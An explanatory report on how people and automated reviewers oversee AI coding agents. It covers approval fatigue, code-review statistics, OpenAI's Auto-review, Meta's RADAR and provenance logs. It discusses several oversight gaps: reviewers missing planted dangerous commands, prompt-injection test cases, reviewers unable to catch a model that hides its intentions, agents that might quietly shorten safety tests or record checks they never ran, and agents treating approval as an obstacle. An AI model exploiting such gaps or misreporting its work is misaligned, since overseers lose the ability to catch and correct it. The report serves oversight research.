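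Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched permission checks off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Anthropic's automated reviewer because fatigue was making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks entirely.

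The same users behave differently when Claude asks them to approve a plan, rejecting it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections surely reflect preferences rather than mistakes in the plan, but people evidently read plans before answering. A company that wants its staff to think before approving would do better to ask them about the design of an experiment than about each of the two hundred commands that carry it out. Approving the plan leaves the commands unchecked, and both Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review now use an automated reviewer to check them.

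### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Unlike fatigue, which comes from the number of requests, it can affect someone who has only one request to review and plenty of time. For example, an agent submits a change with a clear summary, a plausible explanation and a list of passed tests. The engineer reads the summary first, so she starts from the agent's conclusion instead of forming her own. Mitchell and colleagues call this anchoring: people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before they have made up their minds. When she then reads the code, she looks for and finds signs that the summary is right.

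Developers also use time-saving rules of thumb to handle the trade-offs between different kinds of oversight work, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents. Mitchell and colleagues give two examples from research on experienced developers: treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both are sensible most of the time, but the second is much weaker when the agent also wrote the tests, because a misunderstanding of the task can then affect both the code and the tests.

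Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which an operator follows a wrong instruction from an automated aid, from errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported two experiments in 1996, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Both groups performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that staff who may have to explain their work to an auditor will check it more carefully.

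That may be so, but the result compares people who felt accountable with people who didn't. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is accountable might change little. Naming an engineer on every approval takes little effort and probably helps somewhat, but she may still not feel responsible for a change she had four minutes to read.

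People also find it hard to keep looking for something that is rarely there. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

An agent that keeps improving can become safer overall even as its reviewers become less reliable. Suppose half of a poor agent's pull requests contain a serious fault, and reviewers miss faults at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. Of every 100 pull requests, 50 are faulty and reviewers miss 3.5 of those. If a much better agent makes one faulty pull request in 100, reviewers miss a larger share of the faults, but only 0.3 get through. Even if the better agent also submits eight times as many pull requests, 2.4 faults get through, which is still fewer than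 3.5.

However, the reviewer contributes less as the agent improves. She stops 46.5 faults in every 100 pull requests from the poor agent, but only 0.7 from the good one. Dropping the review would be reasonable if all faults were equally bad, but the one fault in a hundred could be a change that disables monitoring or corrupts the results of a safety test. In that case, a 30% chance of missing it is serious.

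Miss rates for reviewing code will differ from those for searching pictures of suitcases, and they could well be higher. Wolfe's volunteers knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the planted commands while trying to finish a coding task, with no warning of danger.

### Pressure to ship

Careful reading takes a reviewer an hour today, but any fault it catches would otherwise have surfaced weeks later, perhaps in someone else's experiment. If there is no fault, the hour looks wasted. People who use coding agents feel this conflict between checking carefully and finishing quickly particularly strongly because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the person overseeing the agent is often the person who wants the task finished.

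Companies can easily measure what they gain by removing an approval. At businesses that adopted Anthropic's auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, since the teams that adopted it may have been faster already. But a manager who sees the figure has an idea of how much manual approval might be slowing work, and no comparable number for the damage it prevented.

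Deadlines can lead to shortcuts that look reasonable to everyone involved. Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional engineer preparing an evaluation report for a model about to be released. One test score swings by six points. Finding the cause would take about two days, but the report is due that week for the release decision, so she runs the test again, gets a normal result and submits it. Her team lead agrees. She has recorded the anomaly as unresolved, but when an auditor asks how she justified leaving out the first result, she can't say. An executive who approved the release based on her report would have relied on evidence that looked accurate but was incomplete.

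Reviewers can face pressure to approve work even when pay and targets don't reward output. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code written, yet its output per engineer rose eightfold. At Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, agents work through the night to improve evaluation scores and return finished pull requests by morning. A reviewer who arrives to several finished changes, each with a better score, has a reason to approve them before reading any.

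Deadline pressure is the least well documented of the four causes. No test like the planted command exists for it, but AI companies could look for the effect in their own records by comparing how long reviewers spend on changes of similar size in the week before a release and in an ordinary week.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires, which is a stronger claim than that people get tired or busy. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do by itself, the less practice and awareness operators have when it fails and they must take over.

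Their argument is roughly this. When an agent does the work, its user stops making the small decisions that kept her informed and instead approves the agent's decisions. She loses what psychologists call situation awareness, her grasp of what the system is doing and what state it is in. Approving routine requests also encourages automatic judgment, and people do not easily switch to deliberate thinking mid-task. Over months, she may lose some of the skill she needs to spot a fault. Developers also commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals may train the next agent as if the work were good.

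This position paper draws on research from many settings, including aviation, essay writing and conversations with chatbots, but none of it took place inside a company training large models. The results from Anthropic's planted commands support the claim about attention, at least within a single session. The claim about gradual decline over months or years is harder to assess, because people may also check less when there is less to find.

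An interview with two members of the Claude Code team shows why it is hard to tell whether approval has become a formality. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu recalls that when she used the first version in early 2025, she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often said no. She now delegates far more, which she attributes to better models. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar says he can't even remember clicking to approve. Their behaviour fits two explanations equally well. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably say that both overseers have lost the habit of checking, while Wu thinks people no longer need to check as much.

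To tell them apart, a company would have to keep the number of faults constant while its staff gained experience with agents. It could plant a few known faults in the work each month and record how many its reviewers found. If they found fewer over time, better models could not be the explanation. Without such a test, the case for long-term decline rests largely on a fairly close analogy with other automated systems.

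Mitchell and colleagues recommend improving human oversight rather than abandoning it. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and design screens that help people reorient themselves, and employers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. These proposals fit the evidence on attention better than adding more approvals of the same kind, which would worsen fatigue.

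### Code review in open-source AI projects

If approval is becoming a formality, signs of it should appear in places like code review. The leading companies keep their review records private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public records from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do notable AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The study covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

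To find out which changes involved AI, they looked for three kinds of trace:

- labels that some tools add to their work, such as "Generated with Claude Code"
- pull requests submitted from an agent's own account
- branches, or working copies of the code, whose names begin with a tool's standard prefix, such as "codex/"

The branch names are the weakest evidence, because a person can choose the same prefix as an AI tool. The researchers checked a sample of changes identified only by branch name and confirmed AI involvement in 95% of those marked "codex/" but only 42% of those marked "claude/". Leaving out the doubtful cases changes the total by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

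By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The real share must be higher, since some tools leave no trace and some projects erase the labels when they merge a change. Many of the "non-AI" changes in the study probably had help from AI. Regular contributors with detected AI use submitted about three times as much code per quarter as in early 2024, but those without it also submitted 2.3 times as much, which is a hint of undetected use.

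Bodkin and colleagues then measured how often a person other than the author reviewed a merged change, and how many comments human reviewers left on particular lines. They treated separately 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a rate that suggests automation, though not necessarily AI.

| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
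|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | No such changes found | 71% | No such changes found | 1.44 |
| Very active accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

The share of ordinary changes that get reviewed has stayed close to 80%. Changes with detected AI use were less likely to be reviewed, by a median of about eight percentage points, but the gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few busy repositories therefore seem to account for most of the gap, and a typical project reviews AI-written changes about as often as others.

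The very active accounts look much worse, and their share of merged changes has tripled, from about 5% to 15%. When the monthly counts for all three types are added up, the share of merged changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. The fall comes from projects that were new to the data or had only recently become active. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the reviewed share went from 76% to 78% over the same period.

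Comments per thousand lines fell much more sharply. Changes without detected AI now get comments at 46% of their early 2024 rate, and changes with detected AI get them at 36% of that same rate. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Most of the drop, however, comes from changes getting larger. The average reviewed change without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell less steeply, from about 1.45 to 1.1. This is what we would expect if reviewers spent roughly the same effort on each pull request, regardless of its length.

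Fewer comments need not mean less understanding. A reviewer has less to say if the code has fewer faults, or if an automated reviewer has already pointed them out. She may have questioned the agent, discussed the change with its author in a chat, or written her objections in the review's overall summary, which the study did not count. The line counts also include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read. Conversely, a reviewer can leave three comments about variable names without understanding what the code does. Even outside the very active accounts, only 20% to 26% of changes had any comments on particular lines.

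Bodkin and colleagues accept that such measures cannot prove whether understanding has fallen. But they cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted how many defects were found after release, so comments are not meaningless. A better measure would be how often reviewers catch known faults, which would require planting faults or tracing later bugs back to the reviews that missed them.

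It is also unclear how closely these projects resemble the work at Anthropic or OpenAI. Open-source reviewers often review strangers' code, and contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI. A company can pay people to review, ask an author to explain a change in person, and discipline someone who approves everything unread. But code output has grown about eightfold at Anthropic and a little under threefold among the regular open-source contributors. If volume is what weakens review, reviewers at Anthropic should be under more strain.

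### Approvals that no longer happen

Some of the clearest information about Anthropic concerns human approvals its staff have chosen to give up. Important parts of Claude Code have a code owner, a named person who must approve any pull request that touches them. One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. For the outer layers of the product, Wu told Willison, an automated reviewer now does the entire review. The team removed human reviewers gradually over more than six months, as the automated reviewer came to catch every known issue in particular files. That record covers only known issues, and once people stop reading those files, the team will mostly learn about missed faults when something goes wrong.

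Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described where this leads in *Steps of AI Adoption*, which he posted in July 2026. Bodkin and colleagues quote his view that Anthropic "is on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, people look at the work only when something flags it, and the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people set the overall intent while hundreds or thousands of agents run.

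Cherny's own work already seems to go beyond that. *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on some days Cherny manages tens of thousands of agents at once. If he divided an eight-hour day equally among 10,000 agents, each would get less than three seconds. Nobody can meaningfully approve work in that time, so he can only choose which agents to look at and what to forbid all of them from doing.

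Removing an approval isn't necessarily worse than keeping an empty one. If the record shows that only an automated reviewer passed a change, nobody will mistake that for a person's judgment, but if an engineer clicked "approve" without reading the change, her colleagues may rely on a check that never took place. The code owners also show that a team can keep human approval for the parts it considers critical while dropping it elsewhere. But Wu and Shihipar were talking about a software product, and their account doesn't establish whether Anthropic uses the same criteria to require human approval for the code that trains its models, where a mistake may be harder to notice and much more expensive to correct.

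### Interrupting instead of approving

There is a more optimistic way to read the decline in approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study of millions of interactions that found experienced users approving less and interrupting more, argues that people are changing how they oversee agents and not simply giving up on it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

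On this reading, a newcomer approves every step because she doesn't yet know which ones matter, while an experienced user knows better when to step in. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The results from the planted commands, published six months later, strengthen this argument considerably, because the check such rules would require missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

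Most interruptions are ordinary steering. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a large sample of them, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to carry on alone. The study doesn't measure how often users interrupted when Claude was about to do something harmful, or how often they should have and didn't, so it doesn't show that interrupting works better than approval.

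The rise from 5% to 9% has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Someone who approves each action can redirect Claude by refusing one, and so has less need to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start than those who stopped after 20.

The study also found signs of less human involvement in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while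 Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The fall in interventions is consistent with Claude making fewer mistakes, but also with staff no longer checking its work.

Users also have to be watching to interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user can easily watch all of it. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long, and nobody at Nuro is likely to be watching at three in the morning.

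Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. Parts of model development are similar in that an engineer can see the error curve shoot up and stop the training run. Other faults give no such sign. If an agent leaves the company's own test questions in a training dataset, the filtering job will still run normally and finish on time, so the person watching it would not think to interrupt.

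## Can an automated reviewer do the approving?

A program could catch that fault by searching the dataset for the test questions, and it would be equally thorough at any time. Companies that automate approvals usually start with fixed rules like this to settle the clear cases. For the other cases, they add a risk score, an automated reviewer (an AI system that approves, rejects or flags work), or both, and people review whatever is still undecided.

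Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a simple form of automated approval. A language model labels each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk and always go to a person, while software may approve changes to styling, documentation or tests. The model must quote lines from the change before it picks a label, which ties its answer to the code. But the label defaults to low when the model finds no evidence of risk, so software may approve a dangerous change if the model fails to detect the danger.

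Other companies have moved the same way. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of its pull requests get no human review. In 2025, GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* promised that developers would always make the final decision on merging. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from its AI reviewer can count towards the approvals a codebase requires. Administrators have to switch this on, and they choose which files it covers. The two statements are compatible if a developer still merges the code, but a second person may never have read it. Anthropic released a test version of a similar product, Claude Ship, in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, presents it as an answer to the queue of unreviewed code. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship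 for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes*, reports that its agents can fix pull requests as well as approve them.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands, but can't access the network. Anything else needs approval. Previously, users could either approve each request themselves or give Codex full access and get no requests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a third option, which OpenAI released in April.

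Codex's sandbox acts as the fixed rule, since actions inside it run without review. When Codex needs to act outside it, a separate agent considers the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

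Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that approval prompts make people less safe. Frustrated users switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Others write very broad standing permissions, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Still others approve commands they don't understand. On this view, an automated reviewer should be compared with what users actually do, including turning the protection off. That seems right for prompts that arrive hundreds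 of times a day. The argument is a much weaker reason to automate a monthly approval, such as one for starting a large training run, because a request that rare frustrates hardly anyone.

OpenAI tested the reviewer for needless refusals on real requests and for wrong approvals mostly on artificial cases. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests, which came from March 2026 and had all been approved by users. The other 0.9% may not all be errors, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening a security setting or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of cases involving the main kinds of attack in which outside text contains malicious instructions for the agent.

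Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The two tests differ too much to compare precisely, but the gap is very wide.

The number of dangerous actions the reviewer approves in real work is harder to estimate, because different catch rates can produce the same number of denials. Suppose all seven denials in OpenAI's illustration were justified. If the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous requests in real work, there were about 7.75 of them among the 720, and it missed fewer than one. If it catches only half, there were 14, and it missed seven.

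OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Its own testers found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves finished code and can merge it, whereas auto-review approves single actions. (A "diff" is Meta's name for a pull request.) Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* why the company wanted it. In a year, the average change that people merged had roughly doubled in length, and each developer submitted 51% more changes a month. Together these imply about three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

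RADAR treats a change differently depending on who or what wrote it.

| Author of the change | What people vet beforehand | Checks on each change |
|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed, fully specified edit | The program, once | Standard exclusions only |
| A tool that uses AI to make bulk edits | The tool's configuration | Risk score and AI review |
| RACER, Meta's coding agent | Each "runbook", a standing prompt for one kind of task | Risk score, AI review, a daily limit and the runbook's record over 60 days |
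| A person | Nothing specific to the change; the author needs an eligible role and a link to an on-call team | Risk score, AI review and lists of forbidden files and phrases |

The risk score ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in Meta's running services. Meta (2025) describes the underlying model as a version of its Llama language model further trained for this purpose. By default, a person's change qualifies only if it ranks among the safest 5%. A change from RACER qualifies if it ranks among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record.

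The AI reviewer then reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as deleting unused code or adding log messages, and for warning signs such as bugs, security weaknesses or major restructuring. It approves a change only if every part is of a safe kind and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A person reviews everything else. People also review all open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that already needed extra reviews. Meta blocks runbooks that have caused incidents and those with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter testing systems without human oversight.

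When a person writes a change, the first level of automated approval lets them merge it at once and get a human review afterwards. A stricter second level removes that review too. Authors can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

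These ratios are weaker evidence of the review's quality than they seem, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the paper's example, the score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even before review. Meta could measure what the review adds by sending a random sample of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

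The reported reversal rate may also be too low, because Meta counts reversals out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it didn't merge. If those changes were never merged, they couldn't have been reversed, and the rate among merged changes would be 54% of the rate for other code rather than 33%.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not establish cause. They are less cautious in saying that letting in the safest 50% of changes, instead of the safest 25%, did not degrade safety. But they give the same two ratios for the whole rollout, with no separate figures for before and after that decision, so the average could hide a later rise in faults.

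### PyTorch's GreenLight

PyTorch is an open-source library that many developers use to build and train models, so a mistake in it can affect a lot of research. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced in a playbook for AI coding that it would build its own version of RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November this version, called GreenLight, could approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

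The playbook limits automated approval to maintainers who can already approve changes to the files in question. People still review contributions from strangers, because RADAR's design depends on trust in the author. PyTorch says it wants to remove delays for easy-to-review pull requests without lowering its standard. Even so, a maintainer's small change may now be merged without a second person reading it. The playbook's evidence is Meta's internal experience, which it sums up as "the RADAR approves are good", without figures.

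PyTorch developers also use mergedog (ezyang, 2026), a tool that reverses the order. A person approves the pull request first, and an AI system then gets it through the automatic tests, repairing simple failures, until a person can order the merge. The code may therefore have changed since the approval, so whoever orders the merge needs to see what is different. GitHub deals with this by cancelling earlier approvals, whether from Copilot or a person, whenever someone adds new code.

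### Anthropic's automated code reviewer

In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. This is a valuable result for a reviewer that works alongside people, because those bugs had got past whatever checks existed at the time.

The retrospective test doesn't show what would happen if the automated reviewer replaced people. Suppose a codebase has 100 serious bugs and human reviewers catch 80. The other 20 cause incidents. The automated reviewer would have caught about seven of those, so using it alongside people would leave 13. If it replaced them and caught 60 of the 80 bugs they used to find, plus the same seven, 33 would get through, compared with 20 when people reviewed alone. The test covers only the 20 bugs that people missed, so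 the 60, which is the figure that matters most for substitution, is a guess.

A company may also tune a reviewer for the wrong job. OpenAI, which has an AI system review all of its pull requests, chose to let the reviewer miss slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that is noisy or slow. That makes sense when a person also reads the code. But when the reviewer has the final say, a false alarm only sends the change to a person, while a missed bug gets merged, so the reviewer should probably accept more false alarms to catch more bugs.

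### When author and reviewer make the same mistake

According to Anthropic, its engineers wrote the code in the retrospective test. Claude now writes most of the code the company merges, so the reviewer is usually another copy of Claude or a closely related model. If a model is wrong about how a library shuffles training data, it may write incorrect code, and a similar model may miss the error when reviewing it.

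Even a modest overlap in misunderstandings could make a reviewer miss many more faults. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the faults in code written by people, and 30% of the faults in AI-written code come from misunderstandings the reviewer shares. If it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, it misses 37% of the faults in AI-written code.

Separating the two roles addresses a different problem. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the working agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. This removes a conflict of interest, but gives the reviewer no knowledge that the author lacked. A model from another company might share fewer misunderstandings, although companies train their models on much of the same text. (Two engineers on the same team share misunderstandings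 too, of course.)

Neither OpenAI's test results nor Meta's incident rates show how much worse a reviewer does on the work of a related model. A company could find out by testing two reviewers on the same set of known faults. If each misses 20% and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of the faults. If both miss close to 20%, the second reviewer catches almost nothing that the first missed.

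### Correct code for the wrong purpose

A change can be free of bugs and still be a bad idea. Suppose an agent shortens a safety test from 2,000 questions to 200 to save computing time. The new code is correct and the test runs ten times faster, but the margin of error roughly triples, and a rare kind of misbehaviour may no longer show up.

Meta's risk score predicts failures in running services, so it probably wouldn't rank a change that weakens a test or contaminates a dataset as dangerous. The outcomes Meta tracks have the same limitation, because such a change rarely takes a service down, and nobody will reverse it if they haven't noticed the harm. Even if RADAR's low incident rate were entirely due to good reviewing, it would be poor evidence for letting a similar system approve the code that trains and tests models.

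PyTorch moves part of this judgment earlier. Before someone assigns agents a large batch of bug fixes, the team is supposed to agree that the fixes together are worth the reviewers' time. Meta does something similar when it vets a runbook, since that one human decision then covers hundreds of changes. This works as long as the changes resemble each other, but a research project is less uniform than a batch of bug fixes.

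People also learn from reviewing each other's work. ezyang (2026), in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, treats review between teammates as a way to develop a shared view of the code over time. Adams and colleagues considered how automating review at Meta could reduce this learning. They think the trade-off is favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those people typically review, but they warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more.

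The line between checking and judging matters most for approvals about harm. NPR (2025) reported that Meta was automating risk reviews of product changes and, according to internal documents, was considering doing the same for reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. But deciding that something is low-risk is a large part of such a review.

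### Wrong approvals, and who answers for them

Companies far more readily publish how much their automated reviewers approve than how often those approvals are wrong. GitHub's announcement gives no accuracy figures. OpenAI's figures come mainly from artificial cases. Meta's figures count only mistakes that led to an incident or a reversal, so they would miss any that went unnoticed or were quietly fixed.

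Meta may already have better evidence. When RADAR lets an author merge first and get a human review later, that review is a direct check on the automated approval. People can also reject an agent's change during a short delay before it merges. Adams and colleagues do not report how often either happens. If reviewers find a serious fault in one of every 1,000 deferred reviews, RADAR's approvals are probably better than most people's. One in 20 would be alarming. (Hurried reviewers would miss some faults here too, so the true rate would be higher.)

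When a wrong approval causes harm, somebody has to answer for it. PyTorch has the clearest rule on this. In the separate repositories where its developers experiment with unreviewed code, whoever runs the agents is accountable for the result and must review the overall design, even if they don't read every line. At Meta, RADAR leaves responsibility for a human-written change with its author, so one person answers for code that two people would once have read.

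Responsibility is less clear for a runbook that may merge up to 2,000 changes a day. The engineer who approves it couldn't read them all, so it would be unreasonable to blame her for one bad line. It is fair to hold her responsible for deciding to trust the runbook, for the limits she set, and for how quickly she stopped it once something went wrong. A record that names her as the approver of all 2,000 changes would hide the difference between approving the runbook and reviewing each change.

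### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, a mechanical check can take over almost all of the reviewer's work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

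aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. The agents wrote the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker confirmed that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Nobody has to trust the agents, or read their work line by line, to know that the formal statement is true.

People must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem. If it covered only even values of n, the checker would accept a proof of a weaker result. If it required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would be trivially true, because no such number exists. A person also has to check the definitions behind the symbols and any assumptions the proof takes for granted. This is quite manageable for Fermat's theorem, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Theorems about more elaborate objects can rest on many layers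 of definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong.

Some work on models comes fairly close to this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In April 2026 the average speed-up was about 52-fold, up from about threefold a year earlier. An approver could spend most of her time on the checks instead of the rewritten code. Unlike a proof, though, the checks cover only the cases somebody thought to test.

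PyTorch might apply the same idea to its main codebase. The project currently accepts no unreviewed AI-written code there, but it is willing to consider some if a person has reviewed a verifier, a separate program that checks what the code produces. For example, an agent might write a complicated program that decides the order of a chip's calculations, and a short verifier could confirm that each calculation comes after the ones it depends on. A bug in the complicated program could still produce a slow order, but the verifier would reject an invalid one. Nobody can write a verifier to check whether 200 safety questions are enough until someone has decided which risks the test must detect and how reliably.

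## What records would let a person reconstruct what was done?

When a mistake gets past every check, somebody has to work out how it happened. Suppose a new model's score on a reasoning test jumps by 13 points and nobody can explain it. Dozens of agents worked on the training code and data over several weeks. Their sessions ended long ago, and the engineers who approved the changes barely remember them. Finding the cause depends on what the company recorded at the time.

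A provenance log records what produced each dataset, piece of code, set of saved weights and test result, and who or what approved it. The company has to keep the log as the work happens. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook that scientists share with AI agents. If someone enters a value without its source, the software marks the source "Unknown", because nobody can reconstruct it later.

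### A graph of what came from what

Such a log is usually a graph, a set of points joined by links. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes a standard for these graphs, W3C PROV. *Soei* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, describes the standard's three kinds of point, which are entities, activities and agents. A dataset is an entity, and the job that filtered it is an activity. "Agent" is broader here than in AI and covers people and organisations as well as software. The links are relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from".

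For a simplified model, the graph might contain these links:

| Activity | What it used | What it produced | Who or what did it | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Raw text, filter code | Filtered dataset | Coding agent | Data engineer |
| Training | Filtered dataset, training code, settings | Saved weights | Training team | Research director |
| Testing | Saved weights, test questions, scoring code | Test score | Evaluation agent | Evaluation lead |
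| Release | Saved weights, test score, safety report | Public model | Product team | Executive |

An investigator can follow the links back from an odd test score towards the raw text, or forward from a fault in the filter to every model and decision it may have affected.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A link to "the filtered dataset" is of little use if somebody can replace the file and keep its name. Recording the file's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from its contents, makes a replacement detectable. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a terabyte of text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If today's file matches the hash in the training record, it is the same data. The hash doesn't show where the data came from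 or whether it is any good. It also can't reveal near-copies, because a test question with one word changed has an unrelated hash.

A digital signature links a file's hash to a person or program. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. This proves that someone with the private key signed exactly that file. But an agent working under an engineer's account may be able to sign as her, so agents need their own keys.

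An append-only log shows whether anyone has altered the records since. In the simplest version, each line includes the hash of the line before, so a change to line 40 no longer matches the hash in line 41. Larger logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash remains. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, this final hash, or root, is

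root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H is the hash function. Changing any entry changes the root. Someone who has the root can also confirm that a particular entry belongs to the log without seeing the rest, which takes only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. However, a company that controls the whole log could rewrite it and calculate a new root, so somebody else needs a copy of the old one.

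None of these methods ensures that an entry is true. If an agent records that it searched for leaked test questions but it never did, the company will have a signed, permanent record of a search that didn't happen. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents an open-source research assistant, addresses this by taking the record "out of the agent's hands entirely". Separate software records each tool the agent used, the inputs, the time, the model, and the hashes of the files the agent read and changed. It marks the link between a step and a change as "inferred" when a neighbouring step could have made the same change. The label is useful because *Soei* found that timing alone can't establish which session produced a file when several agents are at work.

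### The existing standards

Most of the tools for signed records come from ordinary software, where companies worry about someone tampering with a program before it reaches customers.

| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | A shared vocabulary for provenance graphs | Protection against false or altered entries |
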